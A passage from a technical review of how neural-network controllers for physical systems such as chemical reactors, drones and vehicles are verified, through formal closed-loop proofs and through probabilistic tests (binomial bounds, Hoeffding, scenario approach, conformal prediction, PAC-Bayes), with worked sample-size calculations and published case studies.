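Their example is a chemical reactor with four state variables, the concentrations of four substances. They allow an error of up to 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and up to 0.01 on the training data. The Lipschitz constants are 3.15 for the MPC and 3.5 for the network, so δ is 0.006. Covering the relevant states took 6.4 million samples. Solving one MPC problem took 21 milliseconds on average, so solving that many one after another would take about 37 hours. The trained network has about 2,300 parameters and computes an input in 0.59 milliseconds, 35 times faster than the MPC.

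In 100 simulated runs, neither controller violated a constraint, and the network's largest error was 0.0009. The permitted error was more than 50 times larger. This wide margin restricts the reactor, because the MPC must allow for errors of the full permitted size accumulating over its ten-step plan. With the paper's constants, the last planned concentrations must stay about 0.05 mol/L inside their limits, which are 0.4 mol/L apart, so about a quarter of the permitted range is lost.

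The proof also has gaps, because the example supports but does not establish its conditions on the MPC and the samples. The network's Lipschitz constant has a proven limit of 3.5, which training enforces by rescaling the weights, but the MPC's constant comes from numerical derivatives at 10,000 states and could be larger elsewhere. The set of states from which the MPC works is also estimated, using a grid. An MPC's input can change abruptly where different constraints become active, so the theorem requires a nearby sample on the same side of any such change. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this.

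Adding two more concentrations with the same range would multiply the number of samples by about 4,400 under their scaling rule. Solving the MPC problems one after another would then take almost 19 years.

### Proving a probability

All these proofs treat disturbances as bounded or absent. Some plants are better described by probabilities, since a gust strong enough to cause a collision may be possible but extremely rare. If verification required collisions to be impossible, every controller for such a plant would fail.

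Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper limit on the probability instead. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) They divide the state space into cells, and a network verifier finds every action the controller could choose in each cell. If it finds several, the program splits the cell, down to a minimum size. To save time, the program first evaluates the network at the cell's corners, because two different actions there are enough to show that the cell needs splitting.

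The program then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each cell c:

P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ of P(c′).

Here a is any action the controller could choose in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the action's i-th outcome, and c′ is any cell that outcome could lead to. Unsafe cells have P = 1. The program repeats the calculation over all cells until the values converge. Both maxima take the worst case, so the result is never too low.

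The paper illustrates this with a slippery floor that has a pit in the middle. A step goes in the intended direction with a probability of 70%, and in each of the other three with 10%. Suppose that the worst cells above, to the right, to the left and below have the values 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 and 1, the last being the pit. Stepping up then gives

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.129,

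and stepping right gives 0.177. If the network could choose either action in this cell, the cell's value is 0.177, even if it steps right only in one small corner. Smaller cells reduce this pessimism but take more computation, and their number grows quickly with the dimension.

Katz and colleagues applied the method to collision-avoidance networks loosely based on the ACAS X family and report that the limits were tight enough to be meaningful. The probability in this result comes from the plant. Each limit holds for every starting state in a cell and doesn't rely on a test sample, which could mislead. But it depends completely on the assumed outcome probabilities. If the floor is more slippery than modeled, the true risk can exceed the proven limit.

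### Where the claim about missing guarantees still holds

Some neural networks now have formal guarantees, so the general claim that they have none is out of date. The table shows what the closed-loop proofs described above can currently cover.

| Result | State variables | Network | What it establishes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates, Ladner and colleagues | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 parameters | System stays in the certified set, in 6 of 12 problems | Time limits total 0.3 hours |
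| Lyapunov function, Ladner and colleagues | 6 | 275 parameters | Stability condition holds in 68 of 80 rings | Time limits total 0.6 hours |
| Contraction, Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | Controller and distance | Trajectories approach each other in a region | Under 10 minutes, with training |
| Copy of an MPC, Alsmeier and colleagues | 4 | About 2,300 parameters | Stability and constraints, if the estimates hold | 6.4 million MPC problems |

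An engineer who wants a proof no longer has to rule out a neural network if the machine has up to about six state variables and reliable equations. Some properties can be proved for systems with ten state variables if the network is trained with the proof as a goal from the start. Many systems that engineers control with Gaussian processes are about this size, and the guarantees for Gaussian processes also depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

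The claim still holds for most of the machines that people want to control with neural networks. The racing drone Swift's policy has about 21,000 parameters, which is not much larger than an ACAS Xu network with 13,000, so its size alone would not prevent verification. But a closed-loop proof would have to cover 31 inputs, the aerodynamics of a drone near its limits and the errors in its estimate of its own position. For controllers that use camera images, the proof would also need a description of every image the camera could produce. Verifiers can now handle networks with 150,000 inputs, which Geng and colleagues could not assume in 2023, but only for limited changes to a given image.

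## Probabilistic verification after training: the method and its mathematics

A random test gives a weaker guarantee than a closed-loop proof. It certifies that the controller fails from at most a small share ε of the starting states, with a small probability β that the test sample was misleading. But *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that engineers can treat the controller as a black box, so they can test any controller that a computer can run.

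### The procedure

1. Freeze the controller. Nobody changes its weights after this point, or the state estimator and safety filter that run with it.
2. Define success for a whole rollout, for example "the cart stays on its rail for 20 seconds and the pole never falls".
3. Choose β and a distribution of starting states and disturbances, then draw N fresh, independent samples from it.
4. Run the closed loop once from each sample and count the failures k.
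5. Compute ε from N, k and β.

A whole rollout counts as one trial because its states depend on each other. A run of 400 steps gives one result, not 400.

The definition of success depends on what the engineer wants to certify. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test the safe sets that DeepReach computes. They draw starting states from the region the network marks as safe and run the network's safety controller from each one. A rollout fails if it reaches a forbidden state.

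Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, test a network that imitates an MPC. A rollout succeeds if the network's input stays within a permitted distance of the MPC's input at every state until the system reaches a small region around its target. A simple controller with proven stability can take over there, so a finite rollout is enough to establish stability for all later times. The test has to solve the MPC problem at every state, so at 10 milliseconds per problem, 13,809 rollouts of 400 steps would take about 15 hours on one processor core.

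### When no rollout fails

Let p be the controller's fixed but unknown probability of failure on a new sample from the chosen distribution. One rollout succeeds with probability 1 − p, so N independent rollouts all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is larger than ε, this probability is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer therefore chooses N large enough that

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

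A controller whose failure probability exceeds ε then has at most a β chance of passing the test without a failure. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 13.8155/0.0010005 = 13,808.6, so the test needs 13,809 rollouts.

For small ε, N is close to ln(1/β)/ε. Reducing β from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the number of rollouts, to 27,618, while reducing ε tenfold takes about ten times as many. Engineers can therefore choose a very small β, and the number of rollouts they can run mainly limits how small ε can be.

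β is the largest probability with which a bad controller passes the test. If β is one in a million and an engineer tested the same bad controller a million times, with new samples each time, it would pass about once at most. The probability that a controller is bad given that it passed is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the engineer produces bad controllers, which the test does not measure.

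### When some rollouts fail

A large test of a good controller will usually find a few failures. If each rollout failed with probability ε, the probability of at most k failures in N rollouts would be

B(k, N, ε) = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of N. The engineer certifies the smallest ε for which B(k, N, ε) ≤ β. With k = 0, this is the condition derived above.

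To see why this works for every k, suppose the true failure probability is p. The certificate is wrong only if k is so small that the certified ε is below p. Let k′ be the largest such count, and ε′ the value certified for it. The probability of k′ or fewer failures is B(k′, N, p). B falls as the failure probability rises, and p is larger than ε′, so B(k′, N, p) is less than B(k′, N, ε′), which is at most β.

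The table shows how many rollouts are needed to certify ε = 0.001 with β = 10⁻⁶.

| Failures k | Rollouts N | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,809 | 0 |
| 1 | 16,681 | 0.006% |
| 10 | about 34,400 | 0.03% |
| 100 | about 156,000 | 0.06% |

In the usual test, the engineer fixes the number of rollouts N beforehand and computes ε from the observed number of failures k. With 13,809 rollouts, one failure raises ε from 0.10% to 0.12%, and ten failures raise it to 0.25%.

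In an example by Lin and Bansal, 731 of 3,684,118 rollouts failed, or 0.020%. With β = 0.1, they certify a failure probability of at most 0.021%. Lowering β to 10⁻¹⁶ would raise this bound only to about 0.027%. Their earlier method could certify only sets in which no sampled state failed, so a few errors in the network could force engineers to discard much of the region the network marked as safe.

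### Why the size of the network does not matter

The derivation uses only the number of successes and failures, not the state dimension d or the number of weights. The 4,804-parameter network for the cart and pole therefore needs 13,809 rollouts without failure, and GR00T N1, with 2.2 billion parameters, would need the same number. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the country's population.

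A larger machine takes longer to simulate but does not need more rollouts in the random test. Covering a d-dimensional state space with cells of side 0.1, by contrast, takes 10ᵈ samples. The random test still permits some failures, and these may all lie in one small region.

This suits neural networks, because the test needs no error formula and they are fast enough for engineers to simulate thousands of rollouts.

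### Why the samples must be fresh

Suppose a program memorizes a successful sequence of inputs for each of 13,809 starting states and does nothing from any other state. It passes every test on those states, although it may fail from almost every new one.

The claim that all N rollouts succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ holds only if the controller is fixed before the samples are drawn. If training has already adapted the controller to those samples, the probability that all N succeed can be 1, whatever p is.

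The same problem can arise even when the test data are never used in the training loss. Engineers may use them to decide when to stop training, which saved version to keep, or how large a safety margin to set. The final controller then depends on the test sample, and the formula for ε no longer applies.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hertneck and colleagues compute their guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial distribution. If μ is the true success probability and μ̂ the observed success rate, then

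P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ h) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nh²).

Setting the right-hand side to β gives h = √(ln(2/β)/(2N)). For 13,809 rollouts and β = 10⁻⁶, h is 0.0229. If no rollout fails, Hoeffding's inequality certifies a success probability of only about 97.7%, whereas the binomial calculation certifies 99.9% from the same data. Certifying 99.9% with Hoeffding's inequality would require 7.25 million rollouts without failure, 525 times as many.

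Part of the difference comes from bounding errors in both directions, although only an overestimate of safety is dangerous. The one-sided version still certifies only 97.8%. The main reason for the difference is that h is the same for every success rate, so it must be large enough for a controller that fails half the time. Over 13,809 rollouts, the observed success rate of such a controller has a standard deviation of 0.43%, compared with 0.027% for a controller that fails once in a thousand rollouts.

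Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, also imitate an MPC, but use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for the variance of the observed results. In its common form, it would certify about 99.75% here. When each rollout only succeeds or fails, the binomial calculation is still better because it uses the exact distribution of k. Bernstein-type bounds are more useful when each rollout returns a number, such as a cost.

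### The scenario approach

The scenario approach bounds how often a design based on random samples fails on new ones. According to *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026), its distinctive feature is that it certifies a design without a separate test set. The engineer draws N samples, each of which imposes a constraint, and finds the best design that satisfies them all.

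Suppose an engineer wants the narrowest interval that contains a robot's position at the end of each of N sampled runs. This interval runs from the lowest position to the highest, so only two samples determine it. The others could move within the interval without changing it. In a convex problem with m design variables, at most m samples determine the solution, which limits how closely the design can adapt to the sample.

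The engineer may also discard k samples to get a better design. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give the condition for this case:

C(k + m − 1, k) · B(k + m − 1, N, ε) ≤ β.

The interval has two design variables, its ends. If the engineer discards no samples, the condition becomes B(1, N, ε) ≤ β, and 16,681 samples are enough for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶. With one design variable, the condition is B(k, N, ε) ≤ β, as in the test of a finished controller.

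The required number of samples still doesn't depend on the state dimension, but it grows with the number of design variables. If all 4,804 parameters of the cart-and-pole network were design variables, the formula would require about 5 million samples. It also wouldn't apply, because training a network is not a convex problem. *Training with Hard Constraints* avoids both problems by first training the network by any method and then solving a linear program for only some of its parameters.

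### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into bounds that hold for new data with a chosen probability. In the split version, these data play no part in training. Each held-out rollout gets a score for how badly it went. For the braking cart, the score could be minus the smallest distance to the end of the rail, so −0.3 means a margin of 0.3 m, and a score of zero or more means failure.

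The engineer chooses an error rate α and computes a threshold from the N scores. If α is (k + 1)/(N + 1), the threshold is the (k + 1)-th largest score. When k = 0, the threshold is the worst score observed.

The next rollout is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. The probability that it is worse than all 13,809 previous rollouts is therefore 1/13,810, or 0.007%, if there are no ties. This is much smaller than the 0.1% certified earlier from the same number of rollouts, and the calculation does not use β.

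However, 0.007% is an average over all the test samples an engineer could have drawn. A sample that happens to include a very bad rollout sets a cautious threshold, while one that misses the bad cases sets a threshold that new rollouts exceed more often. The probability that the next score exceeds the threshold therefore depends on the sample drawn and is itself random. With k = 0, this probability is larger than ε with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, so it is above 0.007% for about 37% of samples and above 0.1% for one in a million.

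An engineer who runs one test and deploys one controller usually needs the bound that holds for that sample with confidence 1 − β. The averaged statement is more relevant to someone who repeats the procedure for many machines and cares about the overall failure rate.

### Why the two theories give the same bound

Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction is a special case of the scenario approach. The proof treats the threshold g as the only design variable:

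minimize g, subject to sᵢ ≤ g for every score sᵢ that remains after discarding the k largest.

The solution is the largest remaining score. It equals the conformal threshold if k is the whole-number part of (N + 1)α − 1. For example, with 99 scores and α = 0.05, k is 4 and both methods give the fifth-largest score.

Conformal prediction and the scenario approach certify the same ε with the same confidence. In conformal prediction, the probability that a new score stays within the threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. By a standard identity, a variable with this distribution is below 1 − ε with probability exactly B(k, N, ε). The condition in the scenario approach bounds the same quantity, B(k, N, ε) ≤ β.

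O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, also work in the other direction, choosing the scores so that conformal prediction recovers well-known bounds for scenario problems. A later paper with almost the same title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the connection to the case where some samples are discarded, but its main guarantee bounds an average over samples.

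Lin and Bansal apply the conformal result with α set to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of failures in the test. But Dietrich and colleagues point out that conformal prediction requires α to be fixed in advance. A correction for all N + 1 possible values of k divides β equally among them, so each gets β/(N + 1). For 13,809 rollouts without failure, this raises ε from 0.10% to 0.17%.

The certificate doesn't need this correction if the engineer derives it from the binomial distribution, because that derivation already accounts for k being random. Conformal prediction is more useful when the engineer wants a threshold, such as the minimum distance from the end of the rail that 99% of rollouts will maintain.

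### Retraining after a failed test

If a controller fails the test, engineers normally retrain it and test again. Each new test is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck.

Suppose an engineer chooses ε = 5% and β = 5%, which requires 59 rollouts without failure. A controller that fails slightly more than 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing. If the engineer trains 20 such controllers in a row and tests each on fresh samples, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%. The engineer would then deploy that controller as certified with 95% confidence.

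The union bound provides a simple correction. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the engineer plans at most 20 attempts and tests each with β/20, the total probability of a wrong certificate stays below β. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, each test needs 16,803 rollouts instead of 13,809. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the engineer can use β/2 for the first, β/4 for the second, and so on. The first test takes about 14,500 rollouts and the tenth about 20,700.

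*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of loop sequential probabilistic validation and derives sample sizes that keep overall confidence at the chosen level. The total number of test samples depends on how many candidates fail, so engineers can't know it beforehand. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) contrasts this with the scenario approach, in which engineers can compute the number of samples in advance.

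Adding rollouts after a failed test and testing again also uses up part of β. Hertneck and colleagues increase N step by step until the controller passes, and retrain it if N reaches a limit first. Hoeffding's inequality covers one controller and one value of N fixed in advance, so every further check needs its own share of β.

Every retrained controller also needs fresh samples. If the engineer adds the failed test's starting states to the training data and then reuses them in the next test, the rollouts are no longer independent of the controller, and dividing β does not correct for this.

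Repeated testing doesn't lower the confidence level in one case, when the engineer fixes a list of candidates before testing, starts with the most cautious, and stops at the first one that fails. A wrong certificate is then possible only if the first bad candidate on the list passes, which has a probability of at most β. Engineers could use this to enlarge a safe set in steps. It doesn't help with retraining, where they test a new controller because the previous one failed.

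### Choosing among several networks

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, test several networks on the same samples. The engineer trains M candidates before drawing the test sample and runs all of them on it. If N satisfies

B(k, N, ε) ≤ β/M,

then, with confidence 1 − β, every candidate with at most k failures has a failure probability of at most ε. The engineer can choose freely among those that pass, for example by picking the one with the best performance. The candidates' results are not independent of each other, because they share the same samples, but the union bound does not require independence.

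Karg and colleagues also give a formula for N that is easy to compute and slightly too large:

N ≥ (1/ε) (k + ln(M/β) + √(2k ln(M/β))).

The required number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, M. With ε = 0.001, β = 10⁻⁶ and no failures, 1,000 candidates need 20,713 samples, 50% more than a single candidate needs. The engineer still has to run every candidate on all 20,713 samples.

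Their example is a kite that tows a boat. The controller has to keep the kite at least 100 m above the water, but the kite pulls hardest close to this limit. Each of the four networks imitates an MPC that aims to keep the kite 0, 2, 4 or 6 m above the limit. Karg and colleagues chose ε = 0.02 and β = 10⁻⁶ and allowed three failures, for which their formula requires 1,388 runs. The exact binomial condition would need only about 1,140.

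| Margin in training | Runs above 100 m, out of 1,388 | Average pull | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | 227.5 kN | No |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 226.0 kN | No |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 224.2 kN | Yes |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 222.2 kN | Yes |

They chose the network with the 4 m margin because it pulls harder than the other one that passed. Without the allowance for failures, all four would have been rejected.

The method also works when each run returns a number instead of success or failure. Karg and colleagues discard the three worst values and use the next one as a limit. A new run will be worse than this limit with a probability of at most ε. For the chosen network, they certify that the average pull during a 60-second run falls below 111 kN with a probability of at most 2%. This limit is only half the average pull over all runs.

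### Bounds from the training data

When real data is too scarce to set some aside for a test, PAC-Bayes bounds offer a way to certify a controller from the data that trained it. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the use of probability distributions over controllers. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) describes these bounds as typically bounding performance after deployment by performance on the training data plus a complexity penalty.

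The engineer first chooses a distribution P over controllers without looking at the data. Training then produces another distribution Q, which favours controllers that did well on the data, and the engineer draws one controller θ from it. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, apply this to neural networks. If the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1 and there are n training runs, then with confidence 1 − β

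true cost ≤ training cost + (1/τ) ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) + (1/τ) ln(1/β) + τ/(8n),

where τ is a positive number fixed in advance. The term with Q and P is the price of using the data twice. It is large if training has made the chosen controller much more likely than it was before.

If M candidates are equally likely under P and Q puts all its weight on one of them, ln(Q/P) is ln M. Karg and colleagues get the same logarithm from the union bound. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) studies such a finite set of controllers, with a learning algorithm that assigns a probability to each.

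For a network, the term with Q and P can be very large. With n = 13,809 and β = 10⁻⁶, the best τ is about 1,235 if we ignore that term. The last two terms then add 0.022 to the training cost, exactly as much as the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. If training also halves the plausible range of each of 900 weights, Q/P is about 2⁹⁰⁰, and its term adds another 0.5. The bound therefore depends on the number of weights, unlike the test on fresh samples. Other PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter when the training cost is close to zero, but they contain a similar penalty.

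Boroujeni and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that must pass through a narrow gap without colliding. The networks have about 900 parameters, and their design keeps the closed loop stable for any weights if the model is correct and the robots are already stable without the network. For one of the two network types, ordinary training on 32 runs led to collisions in 4.6% of new runs. Drawing the controller from Q reduced this to 0.65–0.91%, depending on how they approximated Q.

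The bounds were less impressive. With 128 training runs or fewer, they were above 1, which made them useless because the cost can't exceed 1. Boroujeni and colleagues then split the data, used one part to choose a better P, and computed the bound from the rest. This brought all the bounds below 1, even with four runs, but it again holds some data back from part of the training, much as a separate test would. Their computable bound also assumes that the controller comes from the exact optimal Q, but in the experiment they drew it from an approximation.

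These bounds apply to the average cost, which combines collisions with control effort and distance from the target, so they do not directly limit the share of runs that end in a collision. An engineer with a fast simulator can usually get a much stronger certificate by running fresh rollouts. PAC-Bayes bounds are more attractive when each run requires an experiment on a real machine.

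## What probabilistic tests have certified in practice

A controller certified at 97% can be safer than one certified at 99%, because researchers test for different things. Some count a rollout as a success if the network stays close to the model predictive controller it imitates, and others if simulated vehicles avoid a collision. All the certificates in this section are based on simulations or on calculations with a model, even where engineers also tried the controller on a real machine.

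### A chemical reactor

When a neural network replaces the optimizer in model predictive control, the controller normally loses its guarantees. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) explain in their review, *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, that properties such as stability and constraint satisfaction hold only if engineers design the approximation to preserve them.

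Hertneck and colleagues allow the network a bounded error. They simulate a chemical reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, and one input, coolant flow. They first design an MPC whose guarantees hold even if every input is wrong by up to η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the input's range.

Such errors push the reactor off its planned path, so the MPC plans with stricter limits than the real ones. At step k of the plan, it shrinks the permitted range by the fraction

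0.0022 × (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), with r = 0.9956.

This adds up the effects of k input errors, each of which fades by the factor r per step as feedback corrects it. The reduction is 0.22% at the first step and about 27% at the end of the 180-step plan, where the limits on each state variable have shrunk from ±0.2 to ±0.145. A larger η would make the network easier to train but shrink the permitted range further.

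A test rollout passes if the network's control input stays within η of the MPC's throughout. The MPC tolerates errors of this size, so its proof of stability and constraint satisfaction also covers the rollout. If the difference exceeds η, the proof no longer applies, but the rollout may still be safe. The certified probability is therefore a lower bound on the probability of safe operation. An older robust MPC design would have allowed errors of at most 10⁻⁴¹ for this reactor, which is far too small for a trained network to achieve.

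Hertneck and colleagues wanted a pass rate of at least 99%. In their test, 99.87% of 34,980 rollouts passed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.87 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the lower bound on the true pass rate is 99%. The bound is this close to the target because their procedure adds rollouts until the bound is high enough.

The network was probably better than its certificate indicated. About 45 rollouts failed, and from that count the binomial calculation would certify about 99.8%, or 99.7% with β = 10⁻⁶. At that β, engineers could check the result up to 10,000 times while adding rollouts, and the total probability of a wrong certificate would stay within 1%.

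The reactor needs a new input every 0.1 seconds. The MPC took 0.71 seconds on average to compute one, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

### A robot arm and an impact wrench

Nubert and co-authors (2020) took the same approach to a robot arm. Their network was about 200 times faster than the MPC it copied, but they found it hard to validate at high probability levels. Extra rollouts shrink the statistical margin, but a network that leaves its tolerance in 3% of rollouts should not pass a test that requires 98% to stay within it, however many are run. If a network fails this way, engineers have to train a more accurate one, design an MPC that tolerates larger errors, or accept a lower probability level.

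An impact wrench tightens bolts with up to 40 hammer blows a second. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that sets the wrench's motor torque 1,000 times a second. The four state variables are the angles and speeds of the hammer and of the spindle that drives it.

In their design, a Gaussian process learns from measurements on the real tool how its spindle deviates from the physical model. An MPC plans with the corrected model, and a neural network learns from 1.5 million of the MPC's solutions. On a desktop processor, the MPC took 116 milliseconds on average to compute an input, over 100 times the deadline. The network averaged 0.24 milliseconds, but its slowest evaluation took 1.64 milliseconds and would have missed the deadline.

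Benazet and colleagues adopted the test that Hertneck and colleagues used on the reactor. The binomial figures in the table are recalculated from the published pass rates.

| | Reactor | Impact wrench |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Permitted error, as a share of the output range | 0.26% | 2% |
| Test rollouts | 34,980 | 35,000 |
| Rollouts within the permitted error | 99.87% | 97.99% |
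| Certified by Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence | 99% | 97% |
| Binomial calculation, 99% confidence | about 99.8% | about 97.8% |
| What the certificate covers | Stability and constraints | Closeness to the MPC |

For the wrench, the test certifies only that the network imitates the MPC closely in at least 97% of rollouts. The 97% is not a probability of safe operation, because Benazet and colleagues do not show that their MPC tolerates errors of 2%. Their MPC also treats the limits on the state as soft constraints, which the optimizer may violate for a penalty.

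Even that level is less reassuring for a tool that repeats its cycle many times a second. The model covers only the motion between blows because the hammer's rebound is too unpredictable to include. If each rollout is one 27-millisecond cycle, and the starting states in use resemble those in the test, the network would exceed the permitted error about once every 1.3 seconds.

Benazet and colleagues also ran the network on the real wrench and show one second of its operation. The angle of the spring at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, which they attribute to a remaining mismatch between model and tool. The hammer stayed within its limit, but this is weak evidence that the network enforces the limit, because the bolt offered only moderate resistance and the hammer also stayed within the limit under the older speed controller. The simulation provides better evidence,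 since over 40 blows the speed controller repeatedly exceeded the limit and the network did not.

### Safe sets for vehicles and rockets

Lin and Bansal test safety itself. In their main example, three simulated vehicles with nine state variables in total drive at constant speed and can avoid each other only by steering. A DeepReach network approximates the safety margin V, and the controller steers in the direction that increases V fastest.

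Because the network makes errors, Lin and Bansal mark a state as safe only if the network's value for it exceeds a chosen level above zero. Raising this level shrinks the set of states marked safe but leaves fewer mistakes in it.

The test uses 3,684,118 rollouts, the number that the zero-failure formula requires for ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. When the level is set high enough that no rollout fails, the test certifies 99.999% safety for a set with a volume of 0.56. Accepting some failures lowers the certified safety to 99.974% but raises the volume to 0.81. The set is then 45% larger, while the limit on failures rises from 10 to 260 per million starting states. Whether the larger set justifies the added risk depends on how serious a failure is, and here a failure is a collision.

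Comparing several levels, like repeating a test, increases the chance of getting a wrong certificate by luck. The increase is harmless here because β is tiny. Even if Lin and Bansal fixed 1,000 levels in advance and tested them all, the probability that any certificate was wrong would be at most 10⁻¹³.

A few bad errors in V can still force the level up and exclude many safe states. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network on simulated rollouts to predict how close each rollout comes to a collision. In the training loss, an optimistic error, which makes a state look safer than it is, counts 1,000 times as much as a pessimistic error of the same size. On a separate dataset, they compare versions of the network by the highest value each gives to any unsafe state, and keep the version for which this value is lowest. They use the retrained network only to choose which states to mark as safe,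 and still use the original network to control the system.

The table shows the volumes they certified with ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Safe volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

For the rocket without no-go zones, most of the gain came from one part of the state space. Rollouts that started there went below the region on which DeepReach had trained, so the network's values were wrong. But the values were still in the right order, which is all that a controller that moves towards higher values needs. The rocket therefore landed safely from many states that the network had marked as unsafe.

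The no-go zones make the task harder because the rocket must avoid them on its way to the landing zone. DeepReach's solution was so poor that no level gave a set with the required safety. The test correctly rejected it, but engineers cannot learn from a rejection alone how to improve the network. Lin and Bansal got that information from the simulated rollouts, and after retraining the network they could certify a sizeable set.

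None of these simulations includes a disturbance such as wind. Lin and Bansal leave safety under worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Controllers that use camera images

Geng and colleagues combine a random test with a proof. They study three simulated systems with image-based controllers: a pendulum, a car that must climb out of a valley, and a cart with a pole. A verifier cannot analyze these controllers directly, so Geng and colleagues train small networks that imitate them but take the system's state as input instead of an image. A verifier then computes every state the system could reach under the small networks.

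Geng and colleagues then measure how far the original controller departs from its imitators. They divide the starting states into regions, 64 for the pendulum, and simulate both controllers from 60 random states in each. For every pair of runs, they record the largest distance between the two trajectories. With an error rate of 5%, split conformal prediction takes the third-largest of the 60 distances as the bound. They widen the verifier's sets by this distance and mark starting states as safe if the widened set at the final time lies entirely within the goal.

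They also tried bounding the difference between the two controllers' actions, and using conformal prediction without a verifier. The table shows the share of truly safe starting regions that each method identified. A region counts as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it succeeded.

| | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Conformal prediction alone | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
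| Verifier, widened by trajectory distance | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Verifier, widened by action difference | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |
| Trajectory distance, with strong noise | 52.7% | 41.9% | 62.5% |

The method with trajectory distances found more of the safe regions than any other method on all three systems, but it missed at least a fifth of them. Bounds on actions work less well because the verifier must assume the worst permitted action at every step, so the resulting sets grow quickly. With only one small network for the whole pendulum problem, this method found 6% of the safe regions.

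Few regions were wrongly marked as safe. With the trajectory method, 97.9% of the regions marked safe on the mountain car were truly safe, as were nearly all of those on the other two systems. Such errors remained rare when Geng and colleagues added noise to the state before generating each image. The noise mainly caused the method to reject more safe regions.

The 5% error rate is an average over the possible samples of 60 runs. By the binomial formula, about one region in 20 gets a bound that holds for less than 90% of its starting states, which would be about three of the pendulum's 64 regions. More runs per region would reduce this variation, but each run requires the system to generate images for the original controller.

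### Machines with unknown dynamics

The tests so far rely on a simulator with known equations. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the dynamics from recorded runs. It trains a network to predict the next state, applies it repeatedly to predict whole trajectories, and uses conformal prediction to put an interval around the predicted state at each step. A starting state passes if none of these intervals contains an unsafe state.

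They use 1,000 runs to compute the intervals and another 2,000 to estimate how many starting states pass. Their theorem then gives

probability of safety ≥ (share that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

Here N is 2,000, and α = 0.1 is the probability that a trajectory leaves its intervals. δ = 0.05 allows for a misleading sample. Ma and colleagues multiply this allowance into the result, while other methods state it as a separate confidence level.

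Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%. If the 1,000 runs used for the intervals were all safe, a direct test on those runs alone would certify 99.7% safety with 95% confidence, without a model of the dynamics. The model is more useful during training, because it lets an optimizer adjust the policy until the predicted intervals stay clear of unsafe states. It also gives a result for each starting state, which a direct test does not.

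The theorem assumes that the intervals hold with 90% probability from every starting state. Standard conformal prediction provides this only on average over starting states. The difference matters little if nearly all starting states pass, because only about 10% of all runs can then leave their intervals.

Ma and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated settings, including a lane-following car, drones in two and three dimensions, and a 72-dimensional navigation task. On the cart and pole, their policy kept a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five competing methods had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps (1 second).

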